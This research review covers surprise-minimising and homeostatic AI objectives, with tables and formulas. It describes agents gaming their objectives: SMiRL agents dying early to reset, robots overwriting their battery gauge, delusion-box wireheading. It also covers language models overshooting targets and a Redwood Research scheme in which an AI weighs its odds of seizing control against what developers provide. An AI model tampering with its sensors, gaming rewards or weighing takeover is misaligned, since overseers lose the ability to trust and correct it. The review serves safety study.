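Kiefer calls an agent deeply aligned if it shares with humans the kind of motivation that makes valuing possible. He accepts that plankton meet this standard, which he says marks a limit of his account but does not think refutes it. Agreement on particular values also depends on a comparable scale of agency, and often on a similar culture and history of learning, about which he says he has little to offer. So if he is right about hardware, a mortal computer could have goals of its own, but its designers would still have to find out what those goals were.

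## What do agents that only minimise surprise do?

The simplest way to build a self-maintaining agent is to leave out the preference table and have the agent avoid surprising observations. If that were enough to produce sensible behaviour, nobody would have to specify a goal, so nobody could misspecify one. The best-known objection is that such an agent would look for an empty, dark room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens there.

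### The dark room problem

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton points out that surprisal depends on the probabilities the agent assigns. If the agent bases them on how often it has received each sensory input, it should block out its senses or move to the least stimulating place it can find. If it can interpret its input in any way, it can avoid the dark room, but then almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise and the theory is true by definition.

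Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. One is $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensory input itself. The other is $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprisal of that input under the model $m$ that the creature embodies. Suppose one room is always dark and another is lit 90% of the time. The averages, in nats, are:

| | Dark room | Lit room |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the input itself | 0 | 0.33 |
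| Average surprisal if the model expects light 95% of the time | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| Average surprisal if the model expects darkness 95% of the time | 0.05 | 2.70 |

A creature that expects light finds the dark room very surprising and leaves. Friston also accepts the last row, and points out that some animals evolved to live in caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means, because agents' prior beliefs, such as an innate aversion to dehydration, define what is surprising for them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the same answer with a condition: agents will obtain the evidence they expect "if they have the right sort of generative model".

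Biologists can accept that condition because evolution supplied the model, but engineers have to meet it themselves, and doing so is most of their work. The last two rows of the table have the same objective and the same rooms, and differ only in a number that somebody has to set. Clark makes a similar point at the end of the conversation, when he says that what needs explaining shifts to how we became creatures like us.

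Thornton illustrates the difficulty with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All of them minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Each one sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first expects solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves around to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world much as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Even this robot fails at its job, because a broadcaster would want the elephant on film.

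Friston answers that only one possible robot has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark objects that someone must first specify the niche in which the robots compete and the period over which to average. Friston says the job is simply to minimise free energy over time. The robot that does nothing seems a strong candidate for selection by that standard.

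Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent. Under simplifying assumptions, minimising free energy means minimising a weighted sum of prediction errors, and an agent that did only this would end up in a dark room. They attribute the paradox mainly to a long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. An agent can remove a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing what it senses. If its model has to be accurate, it changes the prediction and soon predicts darkness perfectly. But if it keeps predicting light, its model is wrong in the dark, and it can remove the error only by finding the light switch.

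This diagnosis explains why an active inference agent need not stay in the dark room, but not what a designer should make the agent predict. A prediction that the agent keeps even when it is false works as a goal, and data about the world can't determine which false prediction the agent should keep.

The dark room argument keeps coming back. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith with the same appeal to the creature's own model. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled optimism*, replied to another version, by Sun and Firestone. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticises one response in this later debate, that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. An agent that looks for dark rooms also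 expects to reach its characteristic states, so optimism in this sense would equally explain why it stays. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several concerns, including whether anyone can specify the niche an organism should seek without just stipulating that it isn't the dark room.

### SMiRL

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a surprise-minimising agent with no preference table and observed its behaviour. They note that many active inference agents encode the task's reward as a fixed prior, whereas theirs estimates what is normal from its own experience.

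At the start of each episode, the program clears its record of past observations. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a new observation $s_{t+1}$. Its reward is

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}),$$

where $p_{\theta_t}$ is a probability distribution fitted to everything it has observed so far in the episode. The program then adds the new observation to the record and refits the distribution. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the total. SMiRL therefore does have a reward function, but the formula doesn't mention any task.

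In the falling-block game Tetris, the distribution gives a separate probability for each square of the board. If a square has been empty in nine of the ten frames so far, finding it empty again earns $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, and finding a block there earns $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30. New blocks keep arriving, so the agent can keep most squares empty only by completing rows, since completed rows disappear.

The agent also receives the fitted distribution and the step count as inputs, because the same picture earns different rewards depending on what came before. This lets it accept some surprise now in return for less later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon robot that builds a shelter, which puts it in unfamiliar situations at first but then protects it from changing weather.

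They compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty and, for reference, with agents that received the task's real reward:

| Environment | What SMiRL learned | What the novelty seekers did |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a 4 × 10 board | Near-perfect play with no deaths after 3,000 rounds of training, level with the agent trained on the real reward | Built more and more varied patterns, so their scores fell |
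| Two scenarios from the shooting game Doom | Dodged fireballs | Got worse over time |
| Cliff: a simulated humanoid slides towards an edge | Braced against the ground and steadied itself at the edge | Jumped off |
| Pedestal: random forces and thrown boxes hit the humanoid | Reliably stayed on | Jumped off |
| Treadmill: the humanoid stands on a platform that moves backwards | Jumped forward to stay on longer, but did not learn to walk well | Rolled around |

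These results are impressive given that the objective includes no term for points or falling. SMiRL also sped up learning when Berseth and colleagues added it to a task reward, most clearly in the harder Doom scenario and in a walking task.

Some of the failures came from too little exploration. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a room they cannot enter. The doors leading to that room change position between episodes. SMiRL alone did not find the room, but it succeeded once the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. A similar bonus improved its gait on the treadmill. The bonus and SMiRL can work together because the bonus measures novelty against all of training, while SMiRL measures surprise within one episode.

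Another failure is more relevant to self-maintenance. In Doom, SMiRL learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode returned it to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to train it in "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces in a single tower and lost, which also kept entropy low. The researchers changed the game so that the board resets after a loss and the episode continues. The good results in both games therefore depended on the researchers first preventing death from ending the episode. The Doom agent dodged fireballs because explosions produce unusual images, and it would not have avoided dying if dying had been more predictable.

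### Why calm environments defeat the method

Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable environments, where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. They measured instability by comparing how varied an agent's observations are under SMiRL, under a novelty-seeking method and under random actions. In these examples, each figure is the difference in estimated entropy from a random agent:

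| Game | Novelty seeker | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In the first three games, random play is about as chaotic as deliberate novelty seeking, so an agent has a lot of disorder to remove, which takes skill. In Berzerk, random play is already nearly as orderly as SMiRL can make it, so an agent can satisfy the objective without learning anything useful. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

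Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect in two small worlds, a static maze with an exit and a field of randomly moving butterflies that the agent can catch. In the maze, the surprise minimiser stood still, while a surprise maximiser, with reward $-\ln p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, found the exit. In the field, the minimiser caught butterflies because each one it removed made the scene more predictable, while the maximiser avoided them.

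An unstable environment is not enough to make a surprise minimiser behave usefully. On the full Atari version of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimiser scored zero, probably because the agent cannot stop the traffic, so crossing the road does not make the picture more orderly. Useful behaviour appears when the agent can reduce the disorder around it by doing what the designer wants.

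Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is unstable. That is true of weather and other people, but some places, such as the inside of a cupboard, hardly change. A household robot could make its observations predictable by tidying the kitchen, by staying in a cupboard or by keeping the family out, and tidying is probably the hardest of the three. The butterfly result is a reason to take the possibility of keeping the family out seriously, because people are among the least predictable things in a house.

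The formula for continuous observations adds a further incentive towards stillness. SMiRL describes each feature $s_i$ by a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the reward, up to a constant, is

$$r = -\sum_i \left(\ln \sigma_i + \frac{(s_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

A feature that sits exactly at its mean contributes $-\ln\sigma_i$ to the reward, which is 0 when $\sigma_i$ is 1, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and 9.2 when it is 0.0001. Unless the programmer sets a minimum for $\sigma_i$, the reward grows without limit as the input stops varying. Self-maintenance was supposed to be attractive partly because the agent would at some point have done enough. Homeostatic objectives, which hold a variable near a target, fit that idea better.

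### What followed SMiRL

Later researchers mostly used surprise minimisation as one component among several. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control (2021)* added it to the reward of an agent in an energy-pricing simulation. Energy use became more consistent, and the best weight found for the surprise term during tuning was about 0.12.

Hugessen and colleagues describe two other projects that tried to combine minimising surprise with maximising it. Fickinger and colleagues (2021) set a surprise minimiser against a surprise maximiser in a game, which made training prone to instability. Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained one agent with two sets of skills. Both projects alternated between the objectives on a fixed schedule.

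Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. Before each episode, a simple trial-and-error rule selects either minimising or maximising surprise. Afterwards, the rule receives the score

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's observations and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the figure for a random agent. The score is high when the agent has changed the amount of disorder in either direction, which the researchers take as a sign of control.

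This adaptive agent solved the maze by maximising surprise and played Tetris well by minimising it. In the butterfly game, it caught more than half of the butterflies on a 32 × 32 field but learned to avoid them on a 10 × 10 field, where even a random agent caught most of them. Random wandering already kept the small field fairly orderly, so avoiding butterflies was as good a way to change the entropy as catching them. The size of the map determined which behaviour the agent learned, since the objective and the butterflies were the same on both fields. Among a set of simplified Atari games, the agent played Freeway about as well as one trained on the real reward, but Space Invaders and Seaquest were poorly suited to this objective because playing them well barely changes the entropy.

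In support of the original idea, *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference (2025)* reports that a network learned Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, by reducing its own local prediction errors. The researchers had expected punishing failures to help, but the network learned about equally well without punishment. They explain that a balanced pole gives stable and therefore predictable input. A pole lying on the ground would be at least as predictable, but standard Cart Pole ends the episode when the pole tips too far, so an agent can't settle into that state.

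*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators (2026)* returns to the maze and the butterflies. It requires one agent to succeed in both with the same objective and settings, without an operator choosing whether surprise is good or bad. Whether an agent should seek or avoid surprise was still an open research problem seven years after SMiRL.

### Curiosity and empowerment

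Curiosity objectives reward the agent for what it fails to predict. A common form is

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the agent's prediction of the next observation. This reward drives an agent out of a dark room and through a maze. Its best-known failure is the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent stays in front of a screen of static because it can never learn to predict the next frame. Some versions reward learning instead of error to avoid this, since static has nothing to teach, though Hugessen and colleagues say that problems often persist.

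Empowerment, which Kiefer also counts as intrinsic motivation, instead rewards an agent for control over its future observations. Static and a dark room where nothing responds both earn it no reward, because its actions can't change what it observes.

Three imaginary rooms separate the objectives. The first is dark and empty, the second has a screen that shows one of four pictures at random, and the third has a lamp that the agent can switch on and off. All figures are in nats:

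| Room | Lowest average surprisal | Highest average surprisal | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pictures | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Lamp with a switch | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An agent that minimises surprise has no reason to leave the dark room, or the third room if it never touches the switch. An agent that maximises surprise goes to the random pictures, and one that maximises empowerment goes to the lamp. All three objectives are reward-free, but they lead to different rooms.

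The free energy principle doesn't settle which objective is right. Hugessen and colleagues trace both SMiRL and empowerment to it, and Kiefer shows that expected free energy without preferences reduces to seeking information. That is why the FrozenLake agent without preferences explored the ice, while a SMiRL agent in the same quiet world would have had a strong incentive to stand still.

### The designer's choices in SMiRL

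Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that a surprise minimiser's behaviour depends strongly on how its state is represented. The Tetris agent observes which squares are full. The humanoid observes its joint angles and the velocities of its limbs, so falling is surprising to it. If it observed only the colour of the sky, it could fall off the cliff without losing any reward. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes instead of writing a reward.

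In Tetris, the researchers also filled the agent's record before play began with pictures of a board they wanted. The agent then built a box or a checkerboard pattern to match. The preloaded record works like an active inference agent's preference table, and a designer can get it wrong in the same ways.

The behaviour also depended on how long the researchers made episodes last, what they made happen after a death and how they modelled the observations. Design decisions had also affected the agents that came to prefer grey walls. A designer using SMiRL has to predict which behaviour will be the most orderly, and the early deaths in Doom and Tetris show that experts can predict wrongly even in simple games.

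Berseth and colleagues also propose using surprise minimisation alongside a reward, to discourage unusual behaviour that the designer probably did not intend. They did not test this. It could help against a hack that produces strange observations, but it would also penalise a sensible response to an emergency. It would not penalise a hack that looks ordinary, like the cleaning robot's habit of avoiding messy rooms.

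## Do bounded targets reduce the harm of a wrongly specified objective?

Unlike SMiRL's reward, which can grow without limit, a homeostatic objective penalises both too little and too much of a variable, so an agent does best by keeping each variable near its set point, or target value. Supporters hope this would limit the harm from a badly chosen target, even in very capable agents.

### Reward as progress towards a set point

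Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned homeostasis into a reward for reinforcement learning. They wanted to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. A list of variables $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, such as glucose level and temperature, describes the animal's internal state, and $H^*$ is the set point. The drive measures how far apart the two are:

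$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}.$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive rises. An outcome that changes the internal state by $K$ earns the resulting reduction in drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

The reward from food therefore depends on the animal's current state. It is large when the animal is starving and can be negative when a meal takes the animal past its set point.

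Suppose an agent regulates its food store and its temperature, and both are below their set points. Let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. Eating raises the food store by one unit, and warming up raises the temperature by one unit.

| Food shortfall | Temperature shortfall | Reward for eating | Reward for warming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.71 |
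| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that always takes the larger reward eats until its shortfalls in food and warmth are equal, then alternates between eating and warming up, and finally rests. It needs no explicit rule for switching, because the drive makes the larger shortfall more rewarding to reduce. A large shortfall in one need also lowers the reward for meeting the other. Reducing the warmth shortfall from 2 to 1 earns 2.71 when the agent is nearly full but only 0.46 when it is very hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite the same pattern in animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. By contrast, an agent that earned 1.1 for every unit of food and 1 for every unit of warmth would eat forever.

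Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive $D(H)$ is equivalent to surprisal if the organism's internal states $H$ have the density $p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}$. A set point is then the peak of a preference distribution.

Rewarding changes in drive can go wrong if the agent does not discount future rewards. The rewards along any path then add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent could let its temperature fall by 15 degrees, restore it later and earn the same total as if it had stayed warm. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this, because the policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation from the set point. A designer could also avoid the problem by penalising the drive itself at every step.

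In one of their simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point without knowing which actions were good. The agents converged on the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps. But each action moved the variable by only one unit and the agent could always reverse it, while many real mistakes are larger or irreversible. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same kind of reward to agents that learn with deep neural networks.

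### What a wrong target costs

Pihlakas (2025), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bounded objectives give an agent less incentive to take extreme actions, because overshooting a target is harmful by the objective's own standard. If the agent has several such objectives, it can't make up for neglecting one by excelling at another, just as eating doesn't make up for a lack of drink. He also wants agents to be somewhat lazy, so that they do a task with few side effects. Kiefer similarly remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a "paperclip maximizer", the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

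The argument works well for a target that is wrong but reachable, as with the water tank that settled at a slightly wrong level.

Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating is a less obvious case. They add a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for very tasty food, whether or not the agent needs it. Their simulated agents started 50 units below the set point. Those with ordinary food returned to it, while those with tasty food ate more and settled above it. To see why they settled, consider a single variable with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so that an agent $d$ units over its set point has a drive of $d^2$. One more unit of food raises the drive by $2d + 1$. If $T = 5$, an agent that looks one step ahead gains nothing by eating more once it is 2 units over, whereas an agent with a reward of 5 per unit and no drive would never stop eating.

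A target that the agent can't reach is much more dangerous. Suppose a typing error sets the food target so high that the shortfall is 100 units, and there isn't enough food to close it. With the drive from the earlier table and a temperature shortfall of 2, the reward is 199 for eating and 0.00075 for warming up. The agent would gather food while it froze. The drive has a lowest value but no highest one, so an agent far from its target behaves like a maximiser. The same property that balanced the two needs can make the agent neglect a correct set point because another one is wrong.

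Bounds don't protect a variable that the designer left out. An agent with set points for only food and temperature has no reason to avoid burning the furniture when it needs fuel.

Designers could try to specify fewer targets and let the agent acquire the rest. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, outlines an agent that starts with a few homeostatic variables from its designer and learns others from experience, without an explicit reward signal. Kelkar counts habits and long-term goals among these variables, and allows that part of the agent could learn one that represents a reward, which the agent's policies would then maximise. An agent built on bounded targets could therefore still acquire an unbounded goal. Kelkar did not implement the design, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

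### The agent that makes sure

A bounded target limits how much of something an agent wants, but it doesn't limit how hard the agent works to be sure of having it. Suppose an agent's objective is worth 1 if a bin contains exactly 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. The agent fills the bin, counts the paperclips and is 99% sure that the number is right. A second count would make it 99.9% sure:

| Number of counts | Probability that the target is met | Gain from the last count | Net gain if each count costs 0.001 |
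|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | | |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

If counting again has no downside for the agent, it should always count again. It should also buy a better camera and put a guard on the bin, since either would make success slightly more likely. The gains shrink quickly, but an agent that maximises expected value takes any gain above zero. A very capable agent with nothing else to do could use enormous resources to raise its chance of success by the last fraction of a percent.

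Continuous variables have the same problem. With a squared penalty, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h - h^*)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[h] - h^*\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(h).$$

A room that averages its target of 21 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, still has an expected penalty of 0.25. The agent can reduce this penalty by insulating the walls or by locking the windows so that nobody can open them.

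Keramati and Gutkin's agents have this tendency. When two compartments supplied the same amount of food on average, the agents learned to prefer the one where the supply varied less. The researchers consider this an advantage, because a rare but severe deviation can kill an animal. Their agents also act before a deviation occurs. In an experiment the researchers model, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without an injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. An agent that anticipates deviations may therefore keep acting even when every variable is at its set point.

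The most direct way to limit effort is to penalize actions. With a penalty of 0.001 per count, the paperclip agent stops after the second count. But the designer then has to set a penalty for every kind of action, and the agent will overuse any action whose penalty is too low. If the penalty applies only to the agent's own effort, the agent can write a second program without that penalty and leave it to guard the bin. The penalty therefore has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, which is harder to measure than its own effort.

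Tolerance bands remove the penalty for small deviations. If any temperature from 19 to 23 °C is acceptable, 21 °C is no better than 22 °C, but the agent still gains by making the temperature less likely to leave the band. If temperatures follow a bell curve around 21 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, they are outside the band 4.6% of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.006%. Reducing it further still helps, but by very little.

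A designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. (Matching a preference distribution has a similar effect, since an agent with a preference of 0.99 for success scores a 99.9% chance as slightly worse than a 99% chance.) The agent then has no reason to prefer or avoid a guarded bin, because plans with and without the guard both pass the test. To rule out extreme plans, the designer would have to limit the agent's search, for example by capping its time and budget or by restricting it to plans that people ordinarily use. These limits would also make an agent with an ordinary reward safer, so they are not a specific advantage of homeostatic objectives.

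### Tests in grid worlds

These arguments assume that the agent pursues the bounded target it was given. Pihlakas built a set of 5 × 5 grid worlds to test this. In one world, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points if its food level is too low or too high, and a third adds the same requirement for drink.

He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and three network designs for each. Every combination had 100 separate training runs of about a million steps. He compared them with random actions, with handwritten rules and with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini, which had only one run per world. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

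| World | Random actions | Best of the nine trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini did almost perfectly when more food was always better. When overeating was penalized, all nine trained agents and GPT-4o mini did about as badly as random actions, although simple handwritten rules were enough to succeed. Keeping the layout fixed helped some DQN agents, but the best still scored only −72.91 with the overeating penalty. The scores combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show whether the agents ate too much. They are evidence that, with these settings, it is much harder to train standard algorithms to keep food intake within limits than to maximize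 it. Pihlakas also saw cases in which DQN did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, which a small number of tests could easily miss.

### Language models that overshoot

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and asked language models to regulate numbers directly. It tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model on each task. At every step, the model saw the full history and chose how much to consume. Consumption raised a variable's level, and a random disturbance then moved the level up or down. The model could not lower a level that was too high, so it had to consume nothing and wait.

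The model lost no points for levels within 10 units of the target. Outside that band, it lost 10 points per unit of deviation. It also earned one point for each unit it consumed, so the objective was not purely homeostatic, but it lost far more points by overshooting the band than it gained. The model received a separate score for each objective.

Both models rarely failed with one target. With two independent targets, both sometimes drove one variable far past its target, often after controlling both well for many steps. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and report no overall failure rates.

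In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units for the second variable, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept increasing the amount by five with a few pauses. At step 99, it consumed 325 units when the variable was 10,984 above its target. That choice earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the deviation.

A third task had no upper targets but gave diminishing returns on two resources, and the model could collect at most 10 units in total per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected only the first resource from step 11 onwards, 10 units at a time, and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, whereas 10 units of the second resource would have earned about 6.3. The models did better when the instructions told them to balance the resources, but they still sometimes failed.

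Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models were not simply losing track of the task, because their failures systematically resemble the behaviour of a runaway optimiser. One possible explanation they give is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent answers. Self-imitation seems to explain the logs better than a drive to maximise does. In another run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second variable more than 200 units over its target. From step 91 it consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3 units. A maximiser would not have steadily reduced its consumption, and a model regulating the variable would have consumed nothing while it was so far over target.

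Either way, the penalty for excess did not stop the models from overshooting their targets. Both models date from 2024, several generations ago, and were only told about their rewards in the prompt, not trained on them, so the results are weak evidence about how often current models would fail. They do suggest testing agents over long runs with several targets, since a short test with one target would have missed most of these failures.

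### Giving an AI enough of what it wants

A related proposal applies to AIs that already want something their developers did not intend. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares such preferences to hunger. Good people get hungry, and almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. The paper suggests that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Its main example is an AI that wants high reward on each task. The developers could compute a training update with maximum reward and never deploy the updated model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise argues that humans can often easily grant what AIs of this kind most want without giving up power.

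To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI two options. One is a guaranteed payment, possibly with a bonus for good work. The other is a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent, then provide that payment throughout deployment unless they catch the AI undermining them.

If all of an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, the AI should find trying to take control worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep satisfying those preferences. An AI that is 70% confident would need at least about a 69% chance of success. The threshold exists because the AI would lose what the developers provide if they caught it. The scheme therefore depends on developers detecting misbehaviour and keeping their promises,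 as well as on the AI's preferences being satisfied.

According to the post, the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what the AI wants. The post describes a test of a version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, with a $50 charity donation as the guaranteed payment. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind, though it reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts. Two attempts are too few to tell whether it had no such preferences, didn't recognise them or had a reason not to reveal them.

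Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences can also make its other preferences more influential. If these made up 90% of its motivation and a desire for power made up the other 10%, satisfying them could leave the desire for power as the main influence on its behaviour, although the AI would still risk losing what developers give it. If the remaining motive were a wish to be helpful, this would be an improvement. Developers would need to know which motive would remain, which is harder than identifying the easily satisfied preferences. The author doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and worries that it would remove early examples of misbehaviour from which researchers could learn.

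An AI may stop trying once it has enough reward. A coding agent that seeks more reward might keep working after its program has failed the tests ten times, while a satisfied agent might give up. Developers could train the satisfied agent to work harder, but the training might make it seek more reward than they can easily provide. Redwood Research raises the possibility of a fundamental trade-off between safety and effort. The same trade-off would apply to homeostatic agents, since a designer who wants an agent to stop once it reaches its target also has to accept work that is merely adequate.

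## Can a self-maintaining agent still tamper with its sensors or misgeneralise?

A homeostatic agent can reach its set point without regulating the variable if it can change the sensor that measures it. A robot that aims for a "full" reading on its battery gauge can get one by driving to the charger or by writing "full" into the gauge's memory.

### Charging the battery or overwriting the gauge

Suppose the robot knows that its battery is low. Its gauge is right 95% of the time. If the robot goes to the charger, it has a 90% chance of getting a full battery, as another robot may be blocking the charger. If it overwrites the gauge instead, the gauge always reads "full" and the battery stays low.

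An active inference agent compares the two plans by their expected free energy, and the lower score wins. In each row below, the agent has a preference of 0.95 for "full" and 0.05 for "low":

| What the preferences cover | Charge | Overwrite the gauge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge's reading | 0.257 | 0.051 | Overwrite |
| The battery, with a correct model | 0.219 | 2.996 | Charge |
| The battery, with a model that leaves out tampering | 0.219 | 0.199 | Overwrite |

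In the first row, charging produces a "full" reading only 86% of the time, while overwriting always does. Curiosity favours charging, because an overwritten gauge gives the robot no information about its battery. But that information adds only 0.21 nats in favour of charging, less than the 0.41 nats that the more reliable "full" readings add in favour of overwriting.

In the second row, the robot's preferences are over the battery's inferred state. The robot predicts that overwriting the gauge reading would still leave the battery low, so the plan scores very badly.

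The robot in the third row also has preferences about the battery, but its model has no state for "battery low, gauge overwritten". Suppose it overwrote the gauge a few times while learning. The gauge read "full" each time, and under the robot's model, only a full battery could explain that reading. If the robot concludes that overwriting the gauge charges the battery to full 95% of the time, then a plan to overwrite it matches the robot's preferences exactly.

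Torresan and colleagues state that the risk term compares the preferences with what the agent believes a plan will do, so minimising it achieves the goal only to the extent that those beliefs reflect the environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends basing an agent's objective on its model of the world as the natural way to avoid wireheading, another name for this kind of tampering. It also warns that a bad model leads to simpler disasters, giving the example that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

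Active inference agents that observe the task's reward and prefer high values of it are in the position of the first row.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of very capable agent would falsify their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent writes for it. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and could not run on any real computer. Their results are informal arguments rather than theorems.

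These agents have utility functions, but the arguments are also relevant to active inference because any bounded utility on observations is the logarithm of a preference distribution, up to an additive constant (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

| Agent | What it gains utility from | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal among its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
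| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to weigh the box against honest work. Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

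$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 67% if honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, and 91% if it yields 0.9, so an agent that gets more reward from honest work may take longer to start tampering.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box on much weaker evidence that it exists. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the real goal is 10 steps away and the box can display the right observations in 3, the agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above $2^{-7}$ (less than 1%) to the box existing.

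The prediction-seeking agent most resembles a pure surprise minimiser. With a delusion box, it can make its own dark room instead of having to find one. Kiefer similarly worries that a powerful text predictor might commandeer resources to keep its inputs easy to predict.

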